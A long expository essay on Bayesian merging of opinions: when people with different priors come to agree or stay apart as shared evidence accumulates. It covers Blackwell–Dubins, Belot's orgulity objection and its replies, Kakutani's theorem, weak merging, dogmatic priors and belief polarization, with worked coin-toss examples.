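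Two people can also differ by only a few percentage points and still disagree greatly about a rare event. If 1,000 tosses produce no heads, Quentin gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.1% and Petra gives it 0.8%. They are less than one point apart, but if heads meant a disaster, Petra would pay eight times as much as Quentin to insure against it. That ratio stays at eight as long as no heads appear.

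### A whole community of priors

The theorem is about two people. In a larger group, every pair may merge at its own pace without the group as a whole ever coming close to agreement. Suppose a group has a member at every prior strictly between 0 and 1, and they all see the same results from the earlier test, which comes out positive with probability 60% if a hypothesis H is true and 30% if it is false. Any two members will eventually agree. But after any number of tests, some members still give H less than 1% and others more than 99%, because their priors were close enough to 0 or 1. If the priors run only from 0.12% to 20%, everyone's probability for H stays between those of the two people at the ends, so the whole group agrees as soon as those two do.

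In 1990, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld extended the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to such groups. One of their results covers a finite list of priors that are all absolutely continuous with respect to each other, together with every weighted average of them. The largest distance between the posteriors of any two members of this group goes to zero almost surely. Bayes's rule turns an average of several priors into an average of their posteriors, with new weights, so two averages are never further apart than the two most distant posteriors from the original list. The distance between each pair on that list goes to zero almost surely, and because there are finitely many pairs, the largest distance does too.

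Schervish and Seidenfeld also studied groups that no finite list can generate. For these, agreement depends on whether the set of priors is compact. Roughly, a compact set includes its limits, and for any tolerance, it has a finite number of members such that every other member is within that tolerance of one of them. The open range of priors between 0 and 1 is not compact because it excludes its limits, 0 and 1.

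How much compactness helps depends on what counts as close. If closeness means a small total variation distance, every member nearly agrees with someone on the finite list about every event, so the same number of observations is enough to bring any pair close with high probability. Compactness guarantees much less if closeness only means giving similar probabilities to short histories. Suppose Petra is sure that her coin is fair, and the other members of her group expect a change like Quentin's after 1,000 tosses, 10,000, 100,000 and so on, with each change lasting as long as the wait for it. The later the change, the longer that person's forecasts match Petra's, so the group is compact in this weaker sense. Every member eventually agrees with Petra, but at any given time someone is still waiting for the change and disagrees with her almost completely.

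### Certain to converge, by whose probabilities?

Others have shared Clark Glymour's objection that the theorems show only that a Bayesian is confident of success. In a 1992 remark that Nielsen and Stewart quote, John Earman complained that the words "almost surely" can serve as a rug to sweep unpleasant facts under. Nielsen and Stewart add that every particular endless sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero, yet one of them will occur.

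The coin of unknown bias has an exception of this kind, in which it lands tails every time, forever. Petra and Quentin both give that sequence probability zero, and if it occurs, their opinions never merge. After 10,000 tails, Petra gives a 98% probability to a long-run frequency of heads above 1 in 3,000, and Quentin gives this about 4%. After a million tails, they disagree just as much about whether the frequency is above 1 in 300,000. The distance between their opinions levels off at about 0.94. Quentin initially gave 10,000 tails in a row a probability of about 1 in 1,250, so such a run isn't absurd by his standards.

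Part of Glymour's objection can be answered in simple problems. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) describes a guarantee that does not depend on the agent's own probabilities. A prior is consistent at a hypothesis if, supposing the hypothesis is true, the posterior has a 100% chance of concentrating around it. David Freedman proved in 1963 that when each observation has finitely many possible results, like a coin toss or a roll of a die, a prior is consistent at exactly those hypotheses for which it gives some probability to every surrounding region, however small. Petra will therefore converge on the coin's bias, whatever it is.

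The guarantee weakens when an observation can have infinitely many results, such as a count with no upper limit. Freedman showed that for any two hypotheses about such a process, some prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of the first and still leads its holder to the second when the first is true. Other priors do lead to the truth in these problems, but giving positive probability to every neighborhood of the truth does not guarantee that a prior will.

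### Belot's objection

Belot's argument goes further than Glymour's. He describes problems in which a Bayesian must be certain of reaching the truth even though failure is, in a precise sense, the typical outcome. He calls this orgulity, an old word for pride.

The precise sense of "typical" comes from topology and can be explained with a game. Two players take turns extending a string of 0s and 1s, adding as many digits as they like each turn. The first player wins if the resulting endless sequence belongs to a given set, and otherwise the second player wins. The set is meagre, or topologically small, if the second player has a strategy that always wins. Belot calls a property typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set.

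Suppose Petra sees the digits of a sequence one at a time and has to judge whether it will end up repeating some block of digits forever, as the binary expansion of a fraction such as 1/3 does. Any finite string of digits is consistent with both answers. Petra thinks there is a 50% chance that fair coin tosses produced the digits, in which case endless repetition has probability zero. She lists the repeating sequences and divides the other 50% among them, giving nine tenths of it to the first, nine hundredths to the second, and so on.

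If the first sequence on her list is all 0s, ten 0s in a row raise her probability of repetition above 99.8%. Five more digits are enough to bring it below 50% if each contradicts the repeating sequence she currently finds most probable, because each such digit cuts the weight of the repeating sequences to a ninth or less but only halves the weight of the coin. A long enough stretch of any repeating sequence that is still possible then raises her probability again. Alternating in this way forever produces a sequence on which her probability never settles.

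Such sequences are typical. Whatever the first player does in the game, the second can use every turn to make Petra change her mind again, so the sequences on which she eventually settles form a meagre set. Belot proves this for every open-minded prior, meaning one for which, after any string of digits, some continuation would raise the probability of repetition to at least one half and another would lower it below one half. A prior that is not open-minded fails differently, because at some point its holder makes up her mind for good while the sequence could still turn out either to repeat or not to repeat.

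Yet by the theorem on convergence to the truth, Petra must give probability zero to the set of sequences on which she fails, so she is as sure of success here as with the coin of unknown bias. Belot notes that Bayesians do admit doubt about questions their evidence cannot settle, such as whether the coin is a nickel or a quarter, but cannot admit doubt about their success here.

The same sequences prevent two people from agreeing. Suppose Quentin differs from Petra only in starting with a 90% probability of repetition instead of 50%. Absolute continuity holds in both directions, so both are certain that their opinions will merge. His odds of repetition are always nine times hers. One digit can at most double her odds, so each time her probability climbs back to 50% or more, it lands between 50% and 67%, and his is then at least 90%. On every sequence that keeps changing her mind, they are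 therefore at least 28 points apart infinitely often. Their opinions fail to merge on a typical set of sequences, to which both assign probability zero.

### Replies to Belot

Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues give the most direct reply in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, where they reject topology as a guide to what a modest person should believe. They apply Belot's notion of typicality to a fair coin. By the law of large numbers, the proportion of heads approaches one half with probability 1. But the sequences in which it does so form a meagre set, since in the game the second player can keep adding heads until they make up 99% of the string, and later add tails until heads make up less than 1%. In a typical sequence, the proportion of heads never settles and keeps coming arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Someone who gave probability zero to every meagre set would have to be certain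 of such swings and could never learn otherwise. Cisewski and colleagues conclude that the standard is self-defeating because it replaces one kind of dogmatism with another.

"Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences" concedes that obeying the rules of probability is not enough to make a person reasonable, since someone who thinks every morning that the world will probably end that afternoon can obey them too. The paper's own test of modesty is whether rival investigators can resolve their disputes by responding to new evidence, and it uses the Blackwell–Dubins theorem to make this test precise. On this view, a failure to agree can reveal that someone's opinion was immodest from the start.

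The reply succeeds against the demand that beliefs should follow topology, but Belot may not need that demand. Nielsen and Stewart argue in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (2019) that his argument can rest on the weaker claim that a rational person should be allowed, though not required, to have some doubt about whether she will converge. The fair coin does not refute this claim, but it does show that a set can be typical in Belot's sense and still deserve little attention.

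Simon Huttegger conceded in 2015 that the result about the infinite limit needs careful interpretation, but replied that the problem largely disappears if convergence is understood as a claim about a large but finite number of observations. Petra then claims only that, after enough digits, her probability will very likely be close to the truth, which leaves some chance of error at every stage. But "very likely" still refers to Petra's own probabilities, so Glymour's objection applies to this version as well.

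Also in 2015, Brian Weatherson accepted Belot's argument against Bayesians who give every event one precise probability. He took it as a reason to represent a person's opinion by a set of probability assignments instead. Each assignment in the set may give probability 1 to its own success, but one assignment can give positive probability to sequences on which another fails.

In *Pride and Probability*, Zaffora Blando (2024) identifies several classes of problems for which convergence to the truth is typical, but shows that every sufficiently complex class also contains problems for which it is not. Whether a 1 will ever appear in a sequence is an easy question, because the second player in the game can settle it by adding a 1. Whether a sequence will repeat forever is harder, because no finite string of digits settles it.

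### Giving up countable additivity

Adam Elga replied in 2016 that Belot's argument depends on countable additivity, an assumption about infinite lists of events that the Blackwell–Dubins theorem also needs. A Bayesian who does not regard countable additivity as a requirement of rationality can doubt that she will converge, and can even expect not to. Elga's reply does not rebut Belot's argument against Bayesians who do regard it as a requirement.

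Pomatto and colleagues give an example of what can happen without the assumption. Quentin is certain that a coin is fair. Petra gives 50% probability to the coin being fair and 50% to it being fair until some unknown date and landing tails forever after. She gives every particular date probability zero, although she is certain that the change, if there is one, has a date. Countable additivity forbids this, but finite additivity, which covers only finite lists of events, allows it.

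At every point in time, Petra gives probability zero to the change having already happened. She therefore forecasts every finite series of tosses exactly as Quentin does, and no result is evidence for or against an eventual change. Quentin is certain that heads will keep appearing forever, while Petra always gives this 50%, so the gap of 50 points never shrinks. Half of her opinion consists of his, so if her probabilities were countably additive, Quentin could be certain that their opinions would merge. Her opinion is an average of two that agree about every finite history, and Pomatto and colleagues show that only such averages can fail to merge when absolute continuity holds. Some opinions that violate countable additivity therefore still merge under that condition.

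The modesty that Elga allows can mislead an agent. Suppose Petra's first possibility is a coin of fixed but unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, instead of a fair coin, and her second is unchanged. Suppose also that the second is true, and that the change occurs after 100 tosses, 50 of them heads. The next 100 tosses all land tails. Petra is sure that no change has happened yet, so she thinks this would be an extraordinary coincidence if the coin were still fair. A low fixed bias explains it much better. She therefore gives odds of billions to one that the bias is fixed, and so that heads will keep appearing forever, which is false. She can work this out before the first toss, so she begins with a 50% probability that the evidence will make her certain of a falsehood. This is humbler than the pride Belot complains of, but hardly better for someone who hopes to learn.

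Pomatto and colleagues also found that without countable additivity it can be impossible to expose a false expert. A tester asks an expert for probabilities for an entire stream of observations, and must say in advance which observations would count against those probabilities. Someone who knows the true probabilities must be likely to pass the test. If the expert may announce any finitely additive opinion that fits Savage's axioms, someone who knows nothing can choose among announcements at random and still probably pass, whatever happens. If the announced opinion must have the merging property, the tester can prevent this by rejecting the expert when some finite history occurs to which the announcement gave a low probability.

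Savage's own result is that the probability of being nearly certain of the truth approaches 1 as the sample grows. This does not require countable additivity, but the stronger claims about infinite sequences and about evidence of any form do.

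## What happens when one side rules out what the other thinks possible?

A stranger has two fair coins and a third with heads on both sides. He picks one without showing it and tosses it repeatedly. Petra thinks he is equally likely to have picked any of the three. Quentin is sure that he picked a fair one, and gives the two-headed coin a probability of zero. After three heads in a row, Petra gives the two-headed coin 80%, and after ten heads 99.8%. Quentin still gives it zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero. A single tail would end the dispute, since Petra would then rule out the two-headed coin too. But as long as heads keep coming, Quentin will give the next toss a 50% probability of heads.

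Quentin has a dogmatic prior, which gives probability zero to something another person takes seriously. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against such priors and thought people should reserve the probabilities 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone proves false or true. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the General Assembly of the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley would give even the idea that the moon is made of green cheese a probability of perhaps one in a million. Someone who gave it zero would still give it zero after astronauts came back with samples of cheese.

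The rule is easy to follow when the possibilities fit on a short list, like the stranger's three coins, but nobody can follow it completely when the stream of observations is endless.

### Why some events must have probability zero

At most ten endless sequences of tosses can each have a probability of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can each have 1/100 or more, and so on. All the sequences to which Quentin gives a positive probability therefore fit on a single list, though the list may be endless. Suppose a new sequence differs from the first one on the list at the first toss, from the second one at the second toss, and so on. It differs from every sequence on the list, so Quentin must give it probability zero. The same construction works for any prior, so even someone who tries to be open-minded must give some sequence probability zero.

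If Petra gives the missing sequence a probability of 10% and otherwise agrees with Quentin, her opinion is not absolutely continuous with respect to his. She could form such an opinion whatever the other person's prior, so no prior is broad enough for every other prior to be absolutely continuous with respect to it.

Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, think that absolute continuity seems harmless because people picture a finite case. Someone who gives the same probability to all 1,024 possible results of ten coin tosses neither rules out nor favors any of them. But if they extend that opinion to an endless series, they become certain that the coin is fair and that heads will make up half of all tosses in the long run.

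### Forecasters with fixed odds

Suppose, as in an example from QuantEcon, that Petra is certain a coin lands heads with probability 75%, and Quentin is certain the probability is 30%. As with the earlier coins of 2/3 and 1/3, their opinions about the whole future stay at the maximum distance of 1, and their forecasts for the next toss stay 45 percentage points apart.

In 1948 the mathematician Shizuo Kakutani found out exactly when such forecasters disagree completely. His theorem covers people who regard the tosses as independent and have fixed their probabilities for every toss in advance. The probabilities can vary from toss to toss, as long as the two people rule out the same results of each toss. If Petra gives heads a probability of p on some toss and Quentin gives it q, the overlap between their forecasts for that toss is

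ρ = √(pq) + √((1 − p)(1 − q))

The overlap is 1 if p equals q and less than 1 otherwise. Kakutani multiplied the overlaps for all the tosses together and showed that only two cases are possible. If the product stays above some positive number, absolute continuity holds in both directions and the two opinions merge. If it shrinks to zero, the opinions are mutually singular and the distance between them is 1 forever.

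For probabilities of 75% and 30%, the overlap for one toss is about 0.893. The product of the overlaps is about 0.00001 after 100 tosses, and it approaches zero as the tosses continue.

Like the proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, this proof uses the likelihood ratio Zₙ, which is Quentin's probability for the first n tosses divided by Petra's. Petra's expectation of √Zₙ equals the product of the first n overlaps. If that product goes to zero, she is certain that Zₙ does too, because a quantity that is never negative can have an average near zero only if it is almost always near zero. She is then certain that her forecasts will beat Quentin's by a factor that grows without limit. By the same reasoning, he is certain that his will beat hers.

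The theorem also covers disagreements that fade. Suppose Petra is certain that the coin is fair, while Quentin thinks it starts biased and slowly becomes fair. He gives heads on toss m a probability of 0.5 + 0.4/m, which is 90% on the first toss, 70% on the second and 63% on the third. Each overlap falls short of 1 by about 0.08/m². These shortfalls have a finite sum, so the product stays above zero and the opinions merge. After 100 tosses, the distance between their opinions is about 0.03.

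If Quentin instead gives heads a probability of 0.5 + 0.4/√m, the shortfalls are about 0.08/m. Their sum grows without limit, so the product goes to zero and the distance stays at 1. Yet by toss 10,000, Petra's and Quentin's forecasts for a single toss differ by only 0.4 of a percentage point. They still disagree completely about some events, such as whether the following score approaches 0. Each head on toss m adds 1/√m, each tail subtracts 1/√m, and the total after n tosses is divided by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. Petra is certain that the score will approach 0 as n grows, and Quentin is certain that it will approach 0.8.

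None of these people learns anything from the tosses, because they were all sure of every probability from the start. When the bias fades quickly, Petra and Quentin come to agree only because the tosses they disagreed about are over.

### Consensus or complete opposition

Most people are less sure of themselves than Kakutani's forecasters, and may only partly rule out what someone else believes. Nielsen and Stewart measure how far they do so by splitting one person's opinion into two parts. Any opinion P can be written as

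P = δPᵃ + (1 − δ)Pˢ

where Pᵃ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pˢ is mutually singular with Q. The number δ lies between 0 and 1, and Nielsen and Stewart call it the degree to which P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q. If δ is 1, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem applies. If δ is 0, the two opinions are completely opposed.

Suppose that Quentin gives a positive probability to every finite history to which Petra does, and that the shared evidence eventually settles every event they have opinions about. Under these assumptions, Nielsen and Stewart prove what they call the Bayesian Consensus-or-Polarization Law:

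P(the distance between the opinions goes to 0) = δ

P(the distance between the opinions goes to 1) = 1 − δ

Petra must therefore be certain that she and Quentin will end up in either full agreement or complete opposition. She would be incoherent if she gave any positive probability to the distance settling at 0.6 or swinging up and down forever. In the earlier example, where she considered every bias possible and Quentin ruled out any bias above 1/2, δ was 1/2.

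To see why the law holds, imagine that a coin lands heads with probability δ, and that the observations come from Pᵃ if it lands heads and from Pˢ if it lands tails. This describes Petra's opinion exactly. If the observations come from Pᵃ, which is absolutely continuous with respect to both P and Q, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem implies that Petra's and Quentin's opinions both approach Pᵃ, and therefore each other. If the observations come from Pˢ, Petra's opinion approaches Pˢ. But some event has probability 1 under Pˢ and probability 0 for Quentin, and updating changes neither probability, so the distance between Petra's and Quentin's opinions approaches 1.

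A coin that may have two heads illustrates the law. Quentin thinks every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so he gives any single bias, and therefore "heads forever", a probability of zero. Petra puts a weight of 0.9 on Quentin's opinion and the remaining 0.1 on heads forever. Her δ is 0.9, so she gives a 90% probability that their opinions will merge and a 10% probability that they will end up completely opposed. Quentin is certain that they will merge, because his opinion is absolutely continuous with respect to hers.

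Now suppose that the first 99 tosses all land heads. Averaged over all the biases, the probability of this is 1/100. Petra's probability of heads forever is therefore

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 1/100) ≈ 91.7%

Quentin still gives zero probability to heads forever. He is certain that a tail will appear at some point, though he gives only a 50% probability to one in the next 100 tosses. If a tail appears, Petra drops her extra hypothesis and their opinions are identical from then on. Until then, the distance between their opinions equals her probability of heads forever.

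### Agreeing only about what comes next

Despite this growing disagreement, both people expect heads on the next toss. After 99 heads, Quentin gives it 99.0% and Petra gives it 99.9%.

| Heads in a row | Distance over the whole future | Gap on the next toss (percentage points) | Largest gap on the next 100 tosses (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| 9 | 0.53 | 4.8 | 47.8 |
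| 99 | 0.92 | 0.9 | 45.9 |
| 999 | 0.991 | 0.1 | 9.0 |
| 9,999 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 1.0 |

This is weak merging without strong merging. As Petra and Quentin see more heads, the gap between their predictions shrinks towards zero for the next toss, the next 100 or any other fixed number. But however many heads they have seen, they still disagree about a long enough stretch of the future. After 9,999 heads, Quentin gives a 50% probability to a tail in the next 10,000 tosses, and Petra gives it about 0.05%. That difference matters a great deal if they are deciding whether to build something that a single tail would destroy.

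In *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions* (1992), the game theorists Kalai and Lehrer extended the work of Blackwell and Dubins to several senses of merging. Leike reports that the version published in 1994 connects weak merging to the likelihood ratio. Petra and Quentin merge weakly if each new observation eventually multiplies the ratio by a number close to 1, and this condition is also nearly necessary. After n heads, the ratio of Quentin's probability to Petra's is 10/(10 + n). This goes to zero, so they do not merge strongly. But the hundredth head multiplies the ratio by about 0.99 and the thousandth by about 0.999, so their forecasts for a single toss converge. For forecasters who are certain of biases of 75% and 30%, every toss changes the ratio by a factor of more than 2, and they do not merge even weakly.

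In 1994, Kalai and Lehrer also proved the converse mentioned earlier. If neither person rules out a finite history that the other thinks possible, strong merging is certain only under absolute continuity. Nielsen and Stewart obtain this directly from their law, since Petra's probability of merging is δ, which is 1 only under absolute continuity.

An even weaker kind of agreement, "almost weak" merging, requires the forecasts to be close on all but a vanishing fraction of days. Suppose Petra is certain that a lamp will be on every day. Quentin agrees, except that he gives it only a 50% probability on days 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They are always 50 points apart on those days, so they do not merge weakly, but only seven such days fall in the first million. Lehrer and Smorodinsky studied conditions for almost weak merging in *Compatible Measures and Merging*. One sufficient condition is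 that the logarithm of the likelihood ratio grows more slowly than the number of observations. In this example, the ratio doubles only seven times in the first million days.

In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer applied results of this kind to game theory. Economists had long wondered how players might arrive at a Nash equilibrium, in which every player's strategy is a best reply to the others' strategies. Kalai and Lehrer considered players who meet repeatedly, update their beliefs about one another by Bayes's rule, and always choose what they expect to be best for themselves. If no player gives probability zero to anything that can happen under the players' actual strategies, they eventually predict one another's behavior well, and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

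That condition is harder to meet in a game than with a coin, because a player's beliefs affect what he does. John Nachbar showed in 1996 that even if players agree on a list of possible strategies and give each some probability, the best reply to those strategies may not be on the list. A player who reasons well may then do something the others have ruled out. Leike solves this problem for a theoretical class of artificial agents by constructing a large set of strategies that contains the best replies to its own members. He shows that agents who learn by a certain randomized method over this set converge to an approximate equilibrium.

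### Bets that both sides expect to win

The usual proof of the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not make clear why absolute continuity is so powerful. Miller and Sanchirico give another proof, in which people who keep disagreeing can keep betting. Suppose Petra gives some event probability p and Quentin gives it a lower probability q. If the event happens, Quentin pays Petra (2 − p − q)/(p − q) dollars. If it does not, she pays him (p + q)/(p − q) dollars. Each then expects to win one dollar.

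Petra gives heads a probability of 75%, and Quentin gives it 30%. He pays her about $2.11 for each head, and she pays him about $2.33 for each tail. By the law of large numbers, Petra is certain that in the long run she will win an average of one dollar per bet, while Quentin is certain that she will lose an average of one dollar per bet. Each is certain of something that the other thinks impossible, which violates absolute continuity.

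Miller and Sanchirico show that this works for any lasting disagreement. If two people's opinions fail to merge, then infinitely often their probabilities differ by at least some fixed amount on an event that a finite number of observations will settle. They can bet on one such event, wait for the result, and then bet on the next. The size of the gap limits the stakes, so a law of large numbers applies even though the bets are not independent. With the possibly two-headed coin, bets on the next toss soon become useless because the forecasts are nearly equal. But after 99 heads, Petra and Quentin can bet on whether the next 100 tosses will all be heads, after 199 heads on whether the next 200 will be, and so on.

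Someone who assumes absolute continuity therefore assumes that two people agree on the long-run result of every such series of bets. Miller and Sanchirico consider this an enormous amount of agreement to assume. They suggest thinking of a prior as a collection of forecasts, one for each possible history. Petra has a forecast for what follows 01, another for what follows 0110, and so on. Bayes's rule only relates these forecasts to her opinion about the whole stream. It does not require her forecasts after long histories to resemble Quentin's.

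In *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* (1997), the same two economists consider two people whose priors are drawn at random from a population. Under a broad definition of random drawing, the two people's opinions are, with probability one, mutually singular and have no chance of merging, even weakly. For example, if everyone is certain of some particular bias, and all biases are equally common, the chance that two people are certain of the same one is zero.

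The result shows that absolute continuity is a substantial restriction that rules out more than a few odd cases. But it does not imply that real people rarely meet the condition, because their priors are not random draws. People learn from the same teachers and textbooks, and they copy each other's assumptions. Miller and Sanchirico accept that we can't expect agreement without real restrictions on beliefs. They want economists to base those restrictions on evidence about how people think, instead of presenting them as part of rationality.

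### Missing the truth without disagreeing about what is possible

Two people can also fail to agree when neither has ruled out the truth or anything close to it. Freedman found misleading priors for observations with infinitely many possible results. If Petra has one of these priors and Quentin has a prior that leads to the truth, they can accept the same likelihoods and still become nearly certain of different answers.

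The failures that he and Diaconis found in 1986 include one in a more ordinary problem, which QuantEcon describes briefly. Someone wants to estimate a fixed quantity from measurements with random errors, but does not know how the errors are distributed. A standard choice is a Dirichlet process, which spreads a prior over a huge range of possible distributions. Even with a prior this broad, the posterior can fail to settle on the quantity's true value.

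A more familiar failure occurs when all the hypotheses a person considers are false. In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk showed that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior then concentrates on the hypothesis closest to the truth, meaning the one that assigns the observations the highest average log probability. If several hypotheses are equally close, the posterior may never settle on one of them.

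Suppose Petra and Quentin both think that a coin's probability of heads is either 30% or 75%, but start with different odds on the two. The true probability is 60%. Each head multiplies their odds on 75% by 2.5, and each tail divides them by 2.8, so the odds double about once every five tosses on average. Both people become nearly certain of 75%, which is false. If the true probability were 50%, both would become nearly certain of 30%, which would also be false.

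If the true probability is about 52.9%, the average change in the log odds is zero, and the odds wander without settling. The gap between Petra's and Quentin's log odds stays the same, as it always does when people accept the same likelihoods. Most of the time both are close to certainty on the same side. But the odds cross even infinitely often, and if the gap is several doublings wide, one of them then thinks the 75% hypothesis likely while the other still thinks it unlikely. Their opinions never merge, although absolute continuity holds in both directions. This does not contradict the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because both give such a series of tosses probability zero.

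People who consider different false hypotheses can do worse. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but Petra considers only 30% and 75%, and Quentin considers only 45% and 90%. As the tosses accumulate, she becomes nearly certain of 75% and he of 45%. They could discover their mistake by counting heads, since neither figure fits a long series with 60% heads. But to correct it they would have to add a hypothesis to which they had given probability zero, and Bayes's rule provides no way to do that.

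### Does rationality require people to share their zeros?

Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity. If it did, lasting disagreement about a shared stream of observations would be evidence that someone was irrational. Absolute continuity is a relation between two opinions, so the requirement would have to specify which opinion the others should be absolutely continuous with respect to. There is no obvious candidate, because no prior is broad enough for all the others. Even if Petra and Quentin both met the condition relative to some approved third opinion, they might not meet it relative to each other. One could be certain of heads forever and the other of tails forever, while the third opinion gives both sequences positive probability.

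Computer scientists have proposed something close to a universal standard. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff described a prior that gives weight to every program a computer could run, with more weight on shorter ones. Leike shows that a person with this prior would merge strongly with any process whose probabilities a computer can calculate. "Heads forever" would get a positive probability, because a very short program prints it. But no computer can calculate the prior itself. The prior also depends on the choice of programming language, which can greatly affect how much evidence a person needs. Leike notes, too, that it does not merge strongly with a coin whose bias is a number that no program can compute. Solomonoff's prior is therefore a useful ideal, but a person who lacks it can hardly be called irrational for that.

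No method of forecasting succeeds everywhere. As Leike also points out, for any forecaster there is a sequence of 0s and 1s in which the forecaster gives each digit at most a 50% probability. Someone who knew that sequence could predict every digit, and the forecaster would never learn to do the same. So in practice people have to choose which possibilities to rule out.

The philosopher John Earman suggested in 1992 that part of what makes a group of scientists a community might be that its members assign zero probability to the same hypotheses. If so, we should expect opinions to merge within a community but not between communities. Consistent with this, astronomers don't argue with astrologers about how many more observations they need, and chemists don't set aside any probability for alchemy.

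Nielsen and Stewart answer that this comes close to begging the question. If scientists count as a community only when their opinions are absolutely continuous, then scientific communities meet the condition by definition. That gives no reason to think that the members of any actual field, department or conference form such a community, which one would have to find out by studying them. Earman's suggestion can still help diagnose a disagreement after the fact, since two groups who go on disagreeing as shared evidence accumulates may assign zero probability to different possibilities. But different likelihoods or uninformative evidence could have the same effect.

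Nielsen and Stewart also consider using absolute continuity to separate radical disagreement from the ordinary kind. One difficulty is that the condition can hold in one direction but not the other, so Petra could disagree radically with Quentin while he disagreed only mildly with her. Another is that it does not track how far apart their probabilities are. They count as radically opposed if Quentin gives an event probability zero and Petra gives it one in a million, but they may not if he gives it 1% and she gives it 99%.

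### A zero and a very small probability

A prior of one in a million is almost indistinguishable from a prior of zero at first, but the difference becomes large in the long run. In the example of the coin that may land heads forever, if Quentin gives this possibility one in a million instead of zero and still spreads the rest of his probability evenly over all biases, he gives it only about 0.01% after 99 heads, against Petra's 91.7%. If the coin keeps landing heads, his probability reaches 50% after about a million heads and 99% after about 99 million, while Petra reaches 99% after 890. With a prior of exactly zero, his probability would stay at zero however many heads he saw.

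A very small prior need not cause such a long delay. Suppose Quentin assigns a probability of one in a million to the stranger having tossed a two-headed coin, and the rest to a fair one. Each head doubles his odds on the two-headed coin, so 27 heads are enough to raise his probability for it above 99%. His prior and the observations are the same as before, but his alternative hypothesis is different. A fair coin is very unlikely to land heads 27 times in a row, whereas a coin with an unknown bias may have a bias close to 100%. People with tiny priors change their minds quickly if their rival hypotheses make the evidence surprising, and slowly if they can adjust those hypotheses to fit.

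Someone who says "zero" may mean a probability too small to be worth stating. One way to find out is to ask what observation would change his mind. If Quentin says that 30 heads in a row would make him suspect a two-headed coin, he did not start at zero. If he says that no number of heads would, Petra has no reason to keep tossing the coin for his benefit. Similarly, a forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a probability of 0.12% has not ruled it out, but we can't tell from that figure alone which of the ways it might happen the forecaster considers impossible.

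## What happens when two people read the same evidence differently?

Alice and Bob glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both see that white has the better position. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she becomes more confident that Smith is the stronger player. Bob believes that Jones is playing white, so he becomes more confident that Jones is. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) use this example in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* to show that two people can reason correctly from the same observation to opposite conclusions. This can happen even if neither Alice nor Bob has ruled anything out, because they differ about who is playing which color and therefore about which player the position favors.

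Psychologists call it polarization when two people move further apart after learning the same evidence. Bayes's rule specifies exactly when this happens.

### The condition for polarization

Unless Petra starts at 0 or 1, her probability for a hypothesis H rises if her likelihood ratio is above 1, falls if it is below 1, and otherwise stays the same. Let P stand for Petra's probabilities and Q for Quentin's, and suppose that she initially gives H no more probability than he does. Evidence E then lowers her probability and raises his exactly when

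P(E | H) / P(E | not H) < 1 < Q(E | H) / Q(E | not H)

Nielsen and Stewart note that this condition covers any finite body of evidence, because we can treat everything the two people have learned as a single event. If the inequalities were reversed, Petra would move up and Quentin down, toward each other. Jern and colleagues point out that psychologists have often considered it reasonable for opponents to move toward each other and irrational for them to move apart. But both patterns require the two people to have likelihood ratios on opposite sides of 1, so people who accept the same ratio always move in the same direction.

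Nielsen and Stewart illustrate the condition with two polling experts and an election among four candidates. Here Petra and Quentin are the experts, and these are their probabilities for who will win:

| Candidate | Party | Petra | Quentin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 2 | First | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 3 | Second | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| 4 | Second | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Petra gives the first party a 5/12 (42%) chance of winning, and Quentin gives it 7/12 (58%). Then candidates 1 and 3 win their parties' primaries. Petra had given these two candidates probabilities of 1/6 and 1/3, which now become 1/3 and 2/3, so she gives the first party 33%. Quentin had given them 1/2 and 1/4, which become 2/3 and 1/3, so he gives it 67%.

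Petra's likelihood ratio for a first-party victory is (2/5)/(4/7) = 0.7, and Quentin's is (6/7)/(3/5), or about 1.43. Petra thinks the first party has nominated its weaker candidate and the second party its stronger one, while Quentin thinks the first party has nominated the strongest candidate of all.

Petra and Quentin agree about what the primaries mean for each candidate, so both rule out candidates 2 and 4 and keep their relative odds for the other two. But "the first party wins" covers two candidates, and the likelihood of a claim that covers several possibilities depends on how a person divides probability among them. People can therefore agree on the likelihood of each possibility and still polarize over a claim that combines several. The general election will end Petra and Quentin's disagreement.

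In another of Nielsen and Stewart's examples, the two people start in complete agreement about how likely something is. As an illustration, suppose a sealed envelope contains the word "heads" or "tails". Petra thinks there is a 10% chance that the word is "heads", and Quentin thinks there is a 90% chance. Before someone tosses a fair coin, both give a 50% probability to the coin matching the word. If the coin lands heads, Petra's probability of a match falls to 10% and Quentin's rises to 90%. If it lands tails, the reverse happens. Both know before the toss that the result will leave them 80 percentage points apart.

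### The death-penalty experiment

The best-known experiment on polarization is Lord, Ross and Lepper's *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization* (1979). Guess and Coppock repeated it for *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (2020), where they describe the original procedure and reprint its results. Lord and colleagues chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty from 151 Stanford students. Each chosen student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. The students saw each study's results first, then its methods and criticisms of it. They rated both studies and reported how their own opinions had changed, on scales from −8 to 8.

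| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| How well the researchers had conducted the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| How well the researchers had conducted the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Reported change in belief in deterrence, after both studies | +1.4 | −1.8 |

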